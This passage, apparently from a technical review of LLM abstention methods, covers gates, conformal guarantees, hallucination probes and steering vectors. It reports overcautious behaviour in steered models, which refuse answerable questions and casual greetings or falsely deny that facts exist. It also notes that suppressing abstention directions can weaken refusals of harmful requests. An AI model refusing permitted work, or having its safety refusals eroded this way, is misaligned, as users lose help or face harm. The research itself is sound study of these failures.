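| | 500 wrong | 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 350 | 70 |
| Right answers withheld | 50 | 90 |
| Answers given | 600 | 840 |
| Wrong answers given | 150 | 30 |
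| Coverage | 60% | 84% |
| Risk without the gate | 50% | 10% |
| Risk with the gate | 25% | 3.6% |

In both sets the gate cuts the odds of a wrong answer to a third. If t is the share of wrong answers it catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

odds of error with the gate = odds without it × (1 − t) / (1 − f),

and here the factor is 0.3/0.9. The first set goes from 1:1 to 1:3, the second from 1:9 to 1:27.

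The gate blocks one right answer for every seven wrong ones in the first set, and nine for every seven in the second. Suppose a right answer scores one point, an abstention scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. The gate then raises the total score if L is above 1/7 in the first set and above 9/7, or about 1.3, in the second. A medical service would keep the gate for both sets, while a pub quiz team would switch it off for the second set, where the questions are easier. As models improve, a gate needs a lower false-alarm rate to stay worthwhile.

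### Putting a guarantee on the error rate

Conformal calibration adds a safety margin to the risk observed on held-out questions, which turns that estimate into a guarantee. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied this method to language models, using a score based on how similar a model rated its own sampled answers. The procedure works with any score, including a probe's output.

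*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets out a version for the risk among given answers. It starts from a very strict threshold, at which the system answers only the questions it is surest of. If n held-out questions pass and a share r of their answers is wrong, the upper bound on the true risk is

r + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the bound is within the target, the procedure loosens the threshold a little and tests again. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

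With δ at 5% and 600 answers, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. If a gate gave 150 wrong answers out of 600 on held-out questions, an error rate of 25%, the bound could only guarantee a risk of at most about 30.5%. With 100 answers the margin is 13.6 points, so the bound could not certify a risk of 10% even if every answer were correct. Other bounds can be tighter, but strict targets always require many graded answers.

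A guarantee can limit the rate of wrong answers over all questions or only over the questions answered. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes an abstention threshold that keeps the rate at which model and gate together hallucinate below a limit. If that rate is counted over all questions, a system that abstains a lot looks more reliable than its answers are. The gate with 500 wrong answers gives a wrong answer to 15% of all questions, but 25% of the answers it gives are wrong. The rate over all questions is also easier to control, because it never rises as the gate gets stricter, which is what standard conformal risk control requires. The rate among given answers rises each time the gate withholds a right one.

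*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) deals with this harder case and also distinguishes it from methods that return a set of candidate answers. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), for instance, computes a score from a model's internal representations and uses it to build a set that contains an acceptable answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That guarantee does not bound the error rate of a system that gives one answer or none.

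All these guarantees assume that new questions and calibration questions are, in effect, drawn at random from the same pool. A service calibrated on exam questions has no guarantee for the questions patients ask. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across questions. A system with a 10% risk overall may be wrong 2% of the time on geography and 40% of the time on drug doses.

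### What the system does instead of answering

When the gate fires, the simplest response is a fixed sentence such as "I don't know". The system can also search for documents and answer again, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a person. This choice affects how serious a false alarm is. In the set with 100 wrong answers, the gate fires 160 times, and 90 of those are false alarms. With a fixed abstention, those 90 users lose a right answer. With a search, they wait a little longer and probably still get one. A human expert would have to check all 160 cases to find 70 errors. The gate should fire more readily when false alarms are less serious.

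The best response also depends on the labels used to train the probe. A gate trained on answerability should lead to a request for the missing detail, since no search will find the dog's weight. A gate trained on whether answers are right or wrong should lead to a search when it blocks the botanist's birth year. When a probe flags one part of a long text, the system can keep the rest. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), probes find an entity that the model has probably made up, and the intervention corrects or retracts that entity. A gate can also switch on a steering vector instead of giving a fixed reply.

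### A gate on the commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues used answerability labels to turn their circuit into a gate. Its features, taken at the last token of the input, are the contributions v_k of 16 to 64 circuit components to the commit-abstain margin, plus summary figures such as their mean and the total for each of the two groups. A small neural network with four hidden layers converts these features into a probability that the question is answerable. The system abstains when this probability is below a threshold set on validation questions. They took 1,000 questions from each of their three benchmarks and kept half for testing.

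They scored each method by how often it made the right decision to answer or abstain. Averaged over ten models and three benchmarks, the main results were:

| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit policy | contributions of circuit components | 0.86 | 81% |
| HaMI | hidden states at selected tokens | 0.84 | 79% |
| Margin, with a threshold of zero | the model's own leaning | 0.78 | 69% |
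| Random components | as many components from outside the circuit | 0.76 | 69% |
| HaloScope | hidden states along a few directions | 0.71 | 67% |
| Multi-LLM | agreement among several models | 0.67 | 67% |
| Semantic entropy | spread of sampled answers | 0.53 | 55% |

The policy beat the model's own margin by 12.2 percentage points. Semantic entropy did little better than guessing.

Most of the gain seems to come from weighting each contribution separately. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature, improved on the margin by 10.6 points, and the neural network added only 1.6 more. Part of the gain could also come from the threshold, since the researchers tuned one for the policy but left the margin's at zero. That part is probably small, because the classifier on random components also had a tuned threshold and made no more correct decisions than the margin.

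It is less clear whether the circuit is necessary. Random components did much worse, so the circuit is a good source of signal. But HaMI uses whole hidden states, without identifying the circuit, and came within about two points of the policy, which had the higher accuracy in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The circuit's main advantage may be that a few dozen numbers are enough, while HaMI needs thousands.

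The policy reduced needless abstention much more than unfounded answers. Needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. The reported error rates imply that about half of the questions were answerable, so unfounded answers must have fallen only from 29.6% to about 24.5% of the unanswerable questions.

A gate that can only withhold answers would miss most of this benefit. Nguyen and colleagues did not test how good the model's answers would be if the system overruled its needless abstentions. They scored only the decision to answer or abstain, so an answerable question counts as a success if the policy lets the model try, even if the model then gets it wrong.

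They also applied the trained policy, without refitting it, to HotpotQA and to SelfAware, which mixes answerable questions with ones that nobody can answer. They added Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B for this test, after locating the circuit and training the policy for each on the original benchmarks. The policy made more right decisions than the margin for all 12 models on both datasets. On HotpotQA, the policy averaged 92% right decisions, compared with 87% for the margin and 90% for HaMI. On SelfAware, the averages were 76%, 67% and 73%. The policy's average gain over the margin across the two datasets was 6.9 points, smaller than on the original benchmarks.

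### Stopping an answer at a token

A long answer can mix true and invented details, and a single score for the whole text can't show which are which. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. The probes target entities such as names, dates, places and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text and can be looked up.

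For training data, they needed long answers with every invented entity marked. They collected more than 20,000 prompts on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and had open models answer a large sample of them. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then labeled each entity in the answers as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. The last two groups counted as hallucinated. Labeling cost about $0.70 per answer.

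The labels are useful but noisy. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes must therefore be labeling errors.

The simple version of the probe is linear and reads a layer near the top of the model. Training it takes some care, because an error may sit in only part of an entity. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the words "born in" are innocent, yet they carry the same label. The training loss therefore has two parts:

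(1 − ω) · Σ_i a_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens in s).

Here p_i is the probe's score for token i, y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and s runs over the entities. BCE, the usual loss for such classifiers, is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. The weight a_i is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, so that the many ordinary words don't dominate the loss. The first part uses each token's score separately. The second uses only the highest score in each entity, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag an invented date, while every token in a correct date has to score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the emphasis from the first part to the second.

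A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the weights of the layers below the probe. The adapters change what the model writes, so this method is partly fine-tuning as well as a gate. When they were trained without restraint, Llama 3.1 8B won only 36% of comparisons against the original model, as judged by another model, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, the model kept its quality and the probe's AUROC on long answers was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

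The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test set | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked mathematics) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The uncertainty scores are semantic entropy and two measures based on next-token probabilities. The strongest argument for probes here is that these scores work poorly on long answers. Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked even less well on long answers, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68. The case for probes is weaker on short answers, because plain next-token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 to 0.92. The TriviaQA scores are also inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that a model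 got right all five times or wrong all five times, and left out the questions in between, which are harder to judge.

The probes had seen no mathematics in training, where errors are wrong results rather than invented names, so the MATH scores suggest that they detect something broader than made-up entities. Probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the AUROC of specialized probes on short answers, but those trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones, however much data they had. This makes such a gate more expensive to build, because long answers cost much more to label. Probes also worked on text written by another model, usually with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

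For the gating test, Obeso and colleagues turned to SimpleQA and used the LoRA probes with the penalty. As soon as any token scored above the threshold, the system stopped the answer and returned an abstention. With a threshold of 0.5, their reported accuracies and answer rates work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right answers, without gate → with gate | Wrong answers, without gate → with gate | Right answers lost |
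|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, coverage fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the share of given answers that were right rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The gate chose well above chance, since withholding answers at random down to the same coverage would have left about 53 right answers instead of 96. Even so, about half of the remaining answers were wrong, and the gate had withheld more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues say that a meaningful cut in hallucination loses about 50% of correct answers, and they call the method impractical for users who want both accuracy and help.

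In the terms of the worked example, this gate caught 83% of the wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 55%. That looks poor next to an AUROC of 0.98 on TriviaQA. Some of the difference is probably because the TriviaQA test left out the in-between questions, while SimpleQA includes them. False alarms are also likely more common because any single token can stop the answer, which gives the probe several chances to raise one. The threshold was a round number, not tuned on held-out questions, and a more lenient one would have kept more right answers and let through more wrong ones.

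Nobody seems to have published a better result on the same test. The later *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear and nonlinear token-level probes on the annotations that Obeso and colleagues released, but it measured detection rather than how many right answers a gate would withhold. The figure of one half applies to models from 2024 and early 2025 that answered few of the questions correctly, and it may not hold for models that answer most of them correctly. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so a gate would withhold more right answers for each error it stopped, unless the probe also improved.

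### Misread text in images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can misread a 50 mph sign as 60 mph. Comparing the meaning of sampled answers does little to catch such errors, which may involve only one character. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each layer on the hidden states of the answer's tokens, picked the five probes that did best on validation data, and used their votes to decide whether to give the answer.

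Across four sets of questions about text in images and video, the vote made the right decision 75.0% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72.7% for Gemma 3 12B. Yao and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6% over the best alternative, but the lead over the strongest alternative for each model was smaller. A copy of Qwen fine-tuned to judge answers reached 72.2%, and agreement among Gemma's sampled answers reached 71.4%. The probes had a clearer lead on video, where they reached 73.8% for Qwen. Qwen was wrong so often on video that always abstaining would have been right about 63% of the time, and several alternatives did little better than that.

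Scores pooled across tasks can make such probes look better than they are. Kogilathota and colleagues probed eight vision-language models at the last token of the question, before the models answered, and the AUROC averaged 0.87 over a mixture of tasks. The AUROC was lower within each of the eight subject areas. In the area with the most errors, questions about time and video, the models hallucinated 47% of the time and the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The pooled score probably comes partly from recognizing which kinds of question are hard, which doesn't help choose among answers to questions of the same kind.

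## Steering the model toward "I don't know"

Unlike a gate, steering lets the model write its own abstention, which can include a request for the dog's weight. In the simplest version, researchers add the same vector for every question, without using a probe. This unconditional steering is most useful if it increases abstention more on the dog question than on a question about the capital of France. If the increase is the same on both, steering only makes the model abstain more often overall.

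### Building the vector

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) ran 1,200 questions from each of four datasets through Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question came with a passage, which lacked the answer in half the cases. At every layer and token position, they took the difference between the mean activations for unanswerable and answerable questions as a candidate vector.

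The positions are those of the few tokens that the chat template inserts between the user's message and the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of the reply.

To choose among the candidates, they added each one at its own layer and position while the model processed held-out questions. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer, so they measured the probability p_un that the reply would begin with the token "un". A candidate's score was the average of

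log( p_un / (1 − p_un) )

over the held-out questions. The winner came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama for all four datasets, and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

Lavi and colleagues sorted questions by whether they were labeled answerable, so their unanswerable set includes questions the model would have answered anyway. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) selected questions by the model's behavior, keeping only unanswerable ones on which it abstained and answerable ones it got right. Their contrast is therefore closer to the model's own decision to abstain or answer. They built the steering vector from sparse autoencoder features, adding the three most typical of abstention and subtracting the three most typical of answering.

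A difference in means picks up every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to abstention. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) reduced this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one or two slots. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year, because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes unanswerable when an invented title, "Starlight Reverie", replaces the real one. They made a third set by replacing the action and object in harmful instructions with harmless ones, and computed one vector from 64 pairs of each kind.

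For comparison, they also built vectors from unpaired sets, such as questions about invented entities from one dataset and real search queries from another. These sets also differ in style and subject, so part of the resulting vector is useless for steering. If the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the useful direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), a push of length 16 moves the hidden state only 8 units in that direction. The rest of the push disturbs the model without helping to steer it. In one-slot pairs, the shared words contribute about equally to both averages, so most of the useless part cancels.

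At equal strength, the vectors from one-slot pairs changed abstention more than the other vectors did for all three kinds of prompt, and they had a noticeable effect even at low strength. The comparison favors them somewhat because the test prompts were also one-slot pairs. Itai and colleagues did not test the vectors on other kinds of data.

### Where to add it, and how strongly

Lavi and colleagues changed one token at one layer, and later tokens can pick up the change through attention. Hasanov and colleagues changed every token in the prompt but none in the reply. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, changed every token at one layer, including those the model was generating.

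Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Itai and colleagues got the strongest effects at layers 17 to 20 of Qwen3 4B's 36 layers, while steering the early layers often garbled the text.

The strength has to fit the model, because the length of hidden states varies enormously. Lim and colleagues measured the median length at each layer and expressed the push as a fraction of it. Their final settings were:

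| Model | Layer | Median length of hidden state | Length of added vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 | 60,779 | 3,039 | 0.05 |

A steering vector long enough to change most of Llama's replies would have little effect on Gemma. Even as a fraction of the hidden state's length, the right strength differs between the two models by a factor of 13. Kumaran and colleagues steered the larger Gemma 3 27B toward low or high confidence using between 1.5% and 6% of the hidden state's length, close to the 5% for the smaller Gemma.

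Steering too strongly garbles the output. Lim and colleagues therefore ruled out any setting at which more than 10% of replies were invalid, for example a few repeated words or mostly symbols. They picked the layer where steering caused the most abstention within that limit, then the smallest strength that reached 95% of that maximum. In Llama, steering more strongly than this reduced abstention because more replies were invalid. Itai and colleagues also found that strong steering garbled replies in Qwen3 4B. In the middle layers, a steering vector of length 16 changed abstention a great deal with little damage, but at length 32, more than 10% of replies were garbled at some layers, for instance by repetition.

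Neither method selects for a vector that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues' score rises when abstention becomes more likely on any question, answerable or not. Lim and colleagues tuned the layer and strength on answerable questions, so they chose settings that cause a lot of over-abstention. This is reasonable for showing that a vector controls abstention, but a developer who wanted a useful system would look for the setting with the largest gap in abstention between the two kinds of question.

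### A constant push on every question

Simple algebra suggests why unconditional steering might not discriminate. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let h·v be a hidden state's score along it. After steering with strength α, the score is

(h + αv)·v = h·v + α.

Every question's score rises by the same amount, so the order of the questions and the gaps between them stay as they were. What happens in later layers can be written with the commit-abstain margin Δ(x), the model's lean toward answering just before it replies. For small pushes, roughly,

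Δ_steered(x) ≈ Δ(x) − α·g(x),

where g(x) measures how sensitive the margin is to the push on question x.

If g is the same for all questions, steering has the same effect as requiring a higher margin before the model may answer. Suppose the margin is 1 for the dog question, 3 for the botanist's birth year, which the model gets wrong, and 9 for the capital of France. Lowering all three margins by 2 makes the model abstain on the dog question, lowering them by 4 makes it abstain on the botanist too, and lowering them by 10 makes it abstain on all three. A moderate reduction would help this model because its margins are in the right order but too high. If the margin were higher for the botanist than for France, no uniform reduction could make the model abstain on the botanist and still answer the question about France. Steering improves on a threshold only if g is larger for the questions that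 call for abstention.

Lavi and colleagues measured abstention at strengths from −2 to +2. At +2, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. At −2, they abstained on 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones. For 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, these rates give:

| | Strength −2 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 97 | 484 |
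| Abstentions on answerable questions | 10 | 476 |
| Answers given | 893 | 40 |
| Share of answers that went to unanswerable questions | 45% | 40% |

Coverage falls from 89% to 4% between the two settings, but the remaining answers are almost as likely to be unfounded as before. Withholding answers at random would have left the share of unfounded answers at 45%.

These are the extremes, though, and the gap cannot be large when steering pushes nearly every question to the same side. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies refusals in general, tested a range of strengths and measured selectivity as the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. Both rates rose with strength for every vector. Vectors for different kinds of refusal behaved almost identically at high strength, but at moderate strength those for requests that lacked detail or exceeded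 the model's abilities took effect more gradually than those for unsafe requests. An experiment at a single high strength can therefore make vectors look more alike than they are.

The vector from Lavi and colleagues does distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones when researchers use it only to score the model's activations, without changing them. They computed h·v, the dot product of the activation and the vector, for each question and called the question unanswerable if the score exceeded a threshold. In Llama, with a vector derived from SQuAD 2.0, this rule flagged 80.3% of the dataset's unanswerable questions and 14.8% of its answerable ones. Scoring preserves the differences between questions, while adding the same large multiple of the vector to every activation obscures them. The threshold needed adjusting for new data. On MuSiQue, the same rule flagged 97.9% of the unanswerable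 questions but also 83.6% of the answerable ones. Resetting the threshold on MuSiQue questions reduced these figures to 76.7% and 22.8%.

In the confidence experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues graded the model's answers, so we can check whether those it still gave were better. Steered toward low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Steered toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Steering mostly changed how often the model answered, since the large cut in coverage lowered risk only from 46.3% to 40.8%. If steering didn't change which of the four options the model chose, about half of the answers it gave under high-confidence steering but withheld under low-confidence steering were right.

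### One vector for several kinds of not knowing

Lim and colleagues asked whether the same vector could control abstention when a passage lacks a fact, when a mathematics problem has no solution, and when a question rests on a false premise. They took about 500 questions for each case, from SQuAD 2.0, UMWP and FalseQA respectively, and computed a difference in means for each dataset.

The cosine similarities between the three vectors ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so they overlap without being the same. To extract the common part, the researchers scaled each vector to length 1, stacked the three as rows of a matrix, and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. The leading direction is the unit vector u that maximizes

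(u·d₁)² + (u·d₂)² + (u·d₃)²,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the scaled vectors. It accounted for 55% to 67% of the total, depending on the model. Three perpendicular vectors would give 33% and three identical ones 100%. The simple average of the three vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.99), so the more elaborate method made little difference here.

Lim and colleagues then steered with the shared vector on answerable questions. For each model and dataset, they used 100 questions on which the unsteered model had not abstained, so the abstention rate started at zero. It rose to between 78% and 100% on the three datasets used to build the vector. On TriviaQA, which was not used to build or tune the vector, it rose to 88% for Llama, 91% for Qwen and 93% for Gemma. A random vector of the same length produced abstention rates of at most 13%.

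A vector derived from passages, mathematics problems and false premises also makes a model abstain on the plain trivia questions in TriviaQA, so it must affect something that the model uses for abstention in general. All the TriviaQA questions have answers and the models had attempted every one before steering, so coverage fell from 100% to between 7% and 12%. Some of the lost answers were presumably wrong, and abstaining on those would be an improvement, but Lim and colleagues did not grade them and say that their results do not show whether the abstentions were warranted.

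Results on other prompts suggest that the shared vector poorly distinguishes prompts that warrant abstention from those that don't. It raised abstention from 0–44% to 88–98% on questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about recent events. But it also raised abstention from 8–14% to 64–90% on short conversational openers, which give no reason to abstain. The steered Llama answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context. Qwen's 64% would probably have been higher, but 13 of its 50 replies were invalid.

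Lim and colleagues counted some wrong answers as abstentions. Asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama said that there was no record of such a person, and the steered Qwen answered "no one". The language model that judged the replies was told to ignore factual correctness and to count any rejection of a question's premise as an abstention. It also recorded whether a reply attempted an answer. On the three original datasets, 97% of Llama's replies and 83% of Gemma's abstained without attempting an answer, but only 28% of Qwen's did. Another 60% of Qwen's replies both abstained and attempted an answer, nearly always by rejecting the premise. A check for garbled text does not catch such fluent denials. The steering vector was built partly from questions with false premises, which may be why it produces them.

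Itai and colleagues kept their vectors separate. The vectors for ambiguity and missing knowledge, each taken from the layer where it worked best, had a cosine similarity of 0.16. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two random directions in Qwen3 4B typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. They also found that the vectors' effects overlapped more than their low similarity would suggest. Subtracting the ambiguity vector made the model abstain less on questions about invented entities. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, the unsteered model recognized that no such country exists, while the steered model named the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson.

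A separate vector can make the abstention more helpful. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, an unsteered Qwen3 4B answered 1940. With the ambiguity vector added, it noted in its written reasoning that there had been more than one bill, and asked which one the user meant. But each of the three vectors also increased over-abstention, so a developer would still need a way to decide which questions to steer on.

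For images, too, results depend on why a question is unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues used a version of steering that steers more strongly when abstention features are already active. It beat several gates based on uncertainty scores when the question did not fit the image or the answer options did not fit the question. It did less well when the right option was merely missing, even though they had included that case when choosing the features. On text, the method helped most with mathematics and less with MuSiQue's multi-document questions.

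### Overlap with refusals for safety

A vector for abstention might also carry part of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Estimates of the overlap vary widely. Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.19 between their vectors for missing knowledge and harmful requests. Lim and colleagues found 0.25 to 0.68 between their shared abstention vector and a vector for safety refusal, depending on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found 0.70 to 0.79.

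Much of the variation probably comes from how the studies built their vectors. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. In each set, one prompt concerns something fictional or unsupported, one is unsafe to answer, and the other two are answerable versions of these. They kept only sets where all six of their models declined the first two prompts and answered the others, so both vectors partly represent declining itself. They also report the overlap at the layer where it is largest. Itai and colleagues selected prompts by content, regardless of how the model responded, used different templates for the two kinds of prompt, and compared vectors from two different layers.

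Son and colleagues describe refusal as a decision in two steps. In the early and middle layers, prompts refused for safety and prompts refused for lack of knowledge move the hidden state in largely the same direction, which the researchers interpret as a commitment to decline. Signs of the specific reason become pronounced only in the last layers, where lack-of-knowledge prompts move the hidden state toward words about availability and uncertainty, and safety prompts move it toward words about law and privacy. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals also recognized lack-of-knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on lack-of-knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals.

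The reasons in steered models' replies fit this account. With Lim and colleagues' abstention vector, 87% to 96% of valid replies used the language of missing information or false premises, compared with 96% to 100% that used the language of safety refusals under the safety vector at the same layer and strength. The two vectors therefore produce different kinds of replies, but their effects are not independent. Lim and colleagues found that suppressing an abstention direction can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, so a developer who steers against over-abstention needs to retest safety.

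### Voicing doubt instead of withholding the answer

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) steer how much doubt a model expresses, so that it can give an uncertain answer with a warning. When asked for the 29th largest city in England, a model may output "It's Bournemouth!" even though its answers vary across repeated samples. The aim is to change this reply to "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth?" or, when the doubt is greater, to "I don't know".

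They define the doubt in a reply as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the reply. In practice, a larger language model rates each reply. The steering vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on questions it answers with much expressed doubt and on questions it answers with little. They add this vector to all tokens at several layers, from the middle of the model onward.

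Unlike the constant pushes above, the strength depends on the question. Let s(x) be the semantic entropy of the sampled answers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(x) be the doubt that the model expresses on its own. Then

α(x) = s(x) − u(x), but never below 0 or above a fixed maximum.

If the samples disagree strongly (0.9) but the answer's wording expresses little doubt (0.1), the gap is 0.8 and the steering is strong. If the samples agree, or the wording already expresses enough doubt, there is no steering. Ji and colleagues steer the model only when a classifier that uses both quantities predicts a wrong answer.

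Averaged over three sets of short factual questions, the results as shares of all questions were:

| Model | Wrong answers stated without doubt | All wrong answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
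| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Before steering, nearly all wrong answers were worded confidently. In Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds of the improvement came from abstention and one third from hedged wording. Steering reduced right answers by 2.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 6.7 points. Dropping answers at random would have removed about 10 points of right answers for the same reduction in wrong ones. This kind of steering does therefore distinguish between right and wrong answers, because its strength varies with the question.

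A gate that reads the same sampled uncertainty might withhold wrong answers equally well, but the vector also lets the model give hedged answers. A person who reads "maybe Bournemouth" can look it up, and still has the answer if it is right. A program that uses the model's replies may ignore the "maybe", in which case only outright abstentions protect it from wrong answers.

Part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. On TriviaQA, a random vector at the same strengths reduced the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B stated without doubt from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real vector reduced them to 19.0%. The real vector had a clearer advantage on Natural Questions and PopQA. On Natural Questions, it reduced these answers from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for the random vector. On PopQA, which contains questions about less well-known entities, it reduced them from 33.7% to 21.6%,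 compared with 28.8% for the random vector. A vector built on TriviaQA did about as well on these two sets as vectors built on the sets themselves.

The method depends on an accurate measure of uncertainty. Correct sampled answers sometimes differ in their extra details, which inflates the uncertainty estimate and makes the model abstain needlessly. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each question. Ji and colleagues therefore tried linear probes that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the hidden state at the end of the question. With these probes, wrong answers stated without doubt by Llama 3.1 8B fell to 28.5% on Natural Questions, nearly as far as with sampling, but only to 29.7% on PopQA and 22.3% on TriviaQA, just one point below the unsteered model.

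## Steering only when a probe fires

A probe can select the questions on which to steer, and a vector can then change the model's behavior on those questions alone. The hidden state h becomes

h + s(x)·αv,

where s(x) is 1 if the probe's score for question x crosses its threshold and 0 otherwise.

Steering only when a probe fires can change which questions the model most favors answering, whereas a constant push keeps them in the same order. Suppose the model favors answering by a margin of 9.5 on the botanist's birth year, which it gets wrong, and by 9 on the capital of France. If the probe flags only the botanist question, the system can lower that margin by 10, so the model abstains on that question and still answers the one about France.

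The design also differs from a plain gate, which withholds every answer it flags. Here, the model still answers a flagged question if the steering is too weak to make it prefer abstaining. This preserves some correct answers that the probe flagged by mistake, but it also lets through some wrong answers that the probe flagged correctly.

The switch can also be gradual. In Hasanov and colleagues' version, s(x) rises from 0 to 1 with the activity of the abstention features, so the model is not steered when those features are inactive. This protects correct answers, but it also misses any error that the model makes without an internal sign of doubt.

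### Why one direction may not do both jobs

The simplest version would use the same direction to score the question and to steer the model. This can go wrong, as in a toy example where the hidden state has only two numbers. On questions the model can't answer, the first number is on average 2 higher than on other questions and the second is 1 higher, so the difference in means is (2, 1). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 16 and the second has a variance of 0.25.

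A probe should rely mostly on the second number, even though its average shift is smaller. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, scoring along (2, 1) gives an AUROC of 0.67. Dividing each number's shift by its variance gives the direction (0.125, 4), which puts very little weight on the first number, and scoring along it gives an AUROC of 0.93.

For steering, the noise matters less than where the push moves the hidden state. If the model's behavior depends on movement along the difference in means, (2, 1), a push along the probe's direction has only 47% of the effect of an equally long push along (2, 1), because the cosine between the two directions is 0.47.

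Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave this way. They built a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how hidden states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for that variation, as in the toy example. As λ grows, the correction fades and w approaches plain Δμ. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance within a class per dimension.

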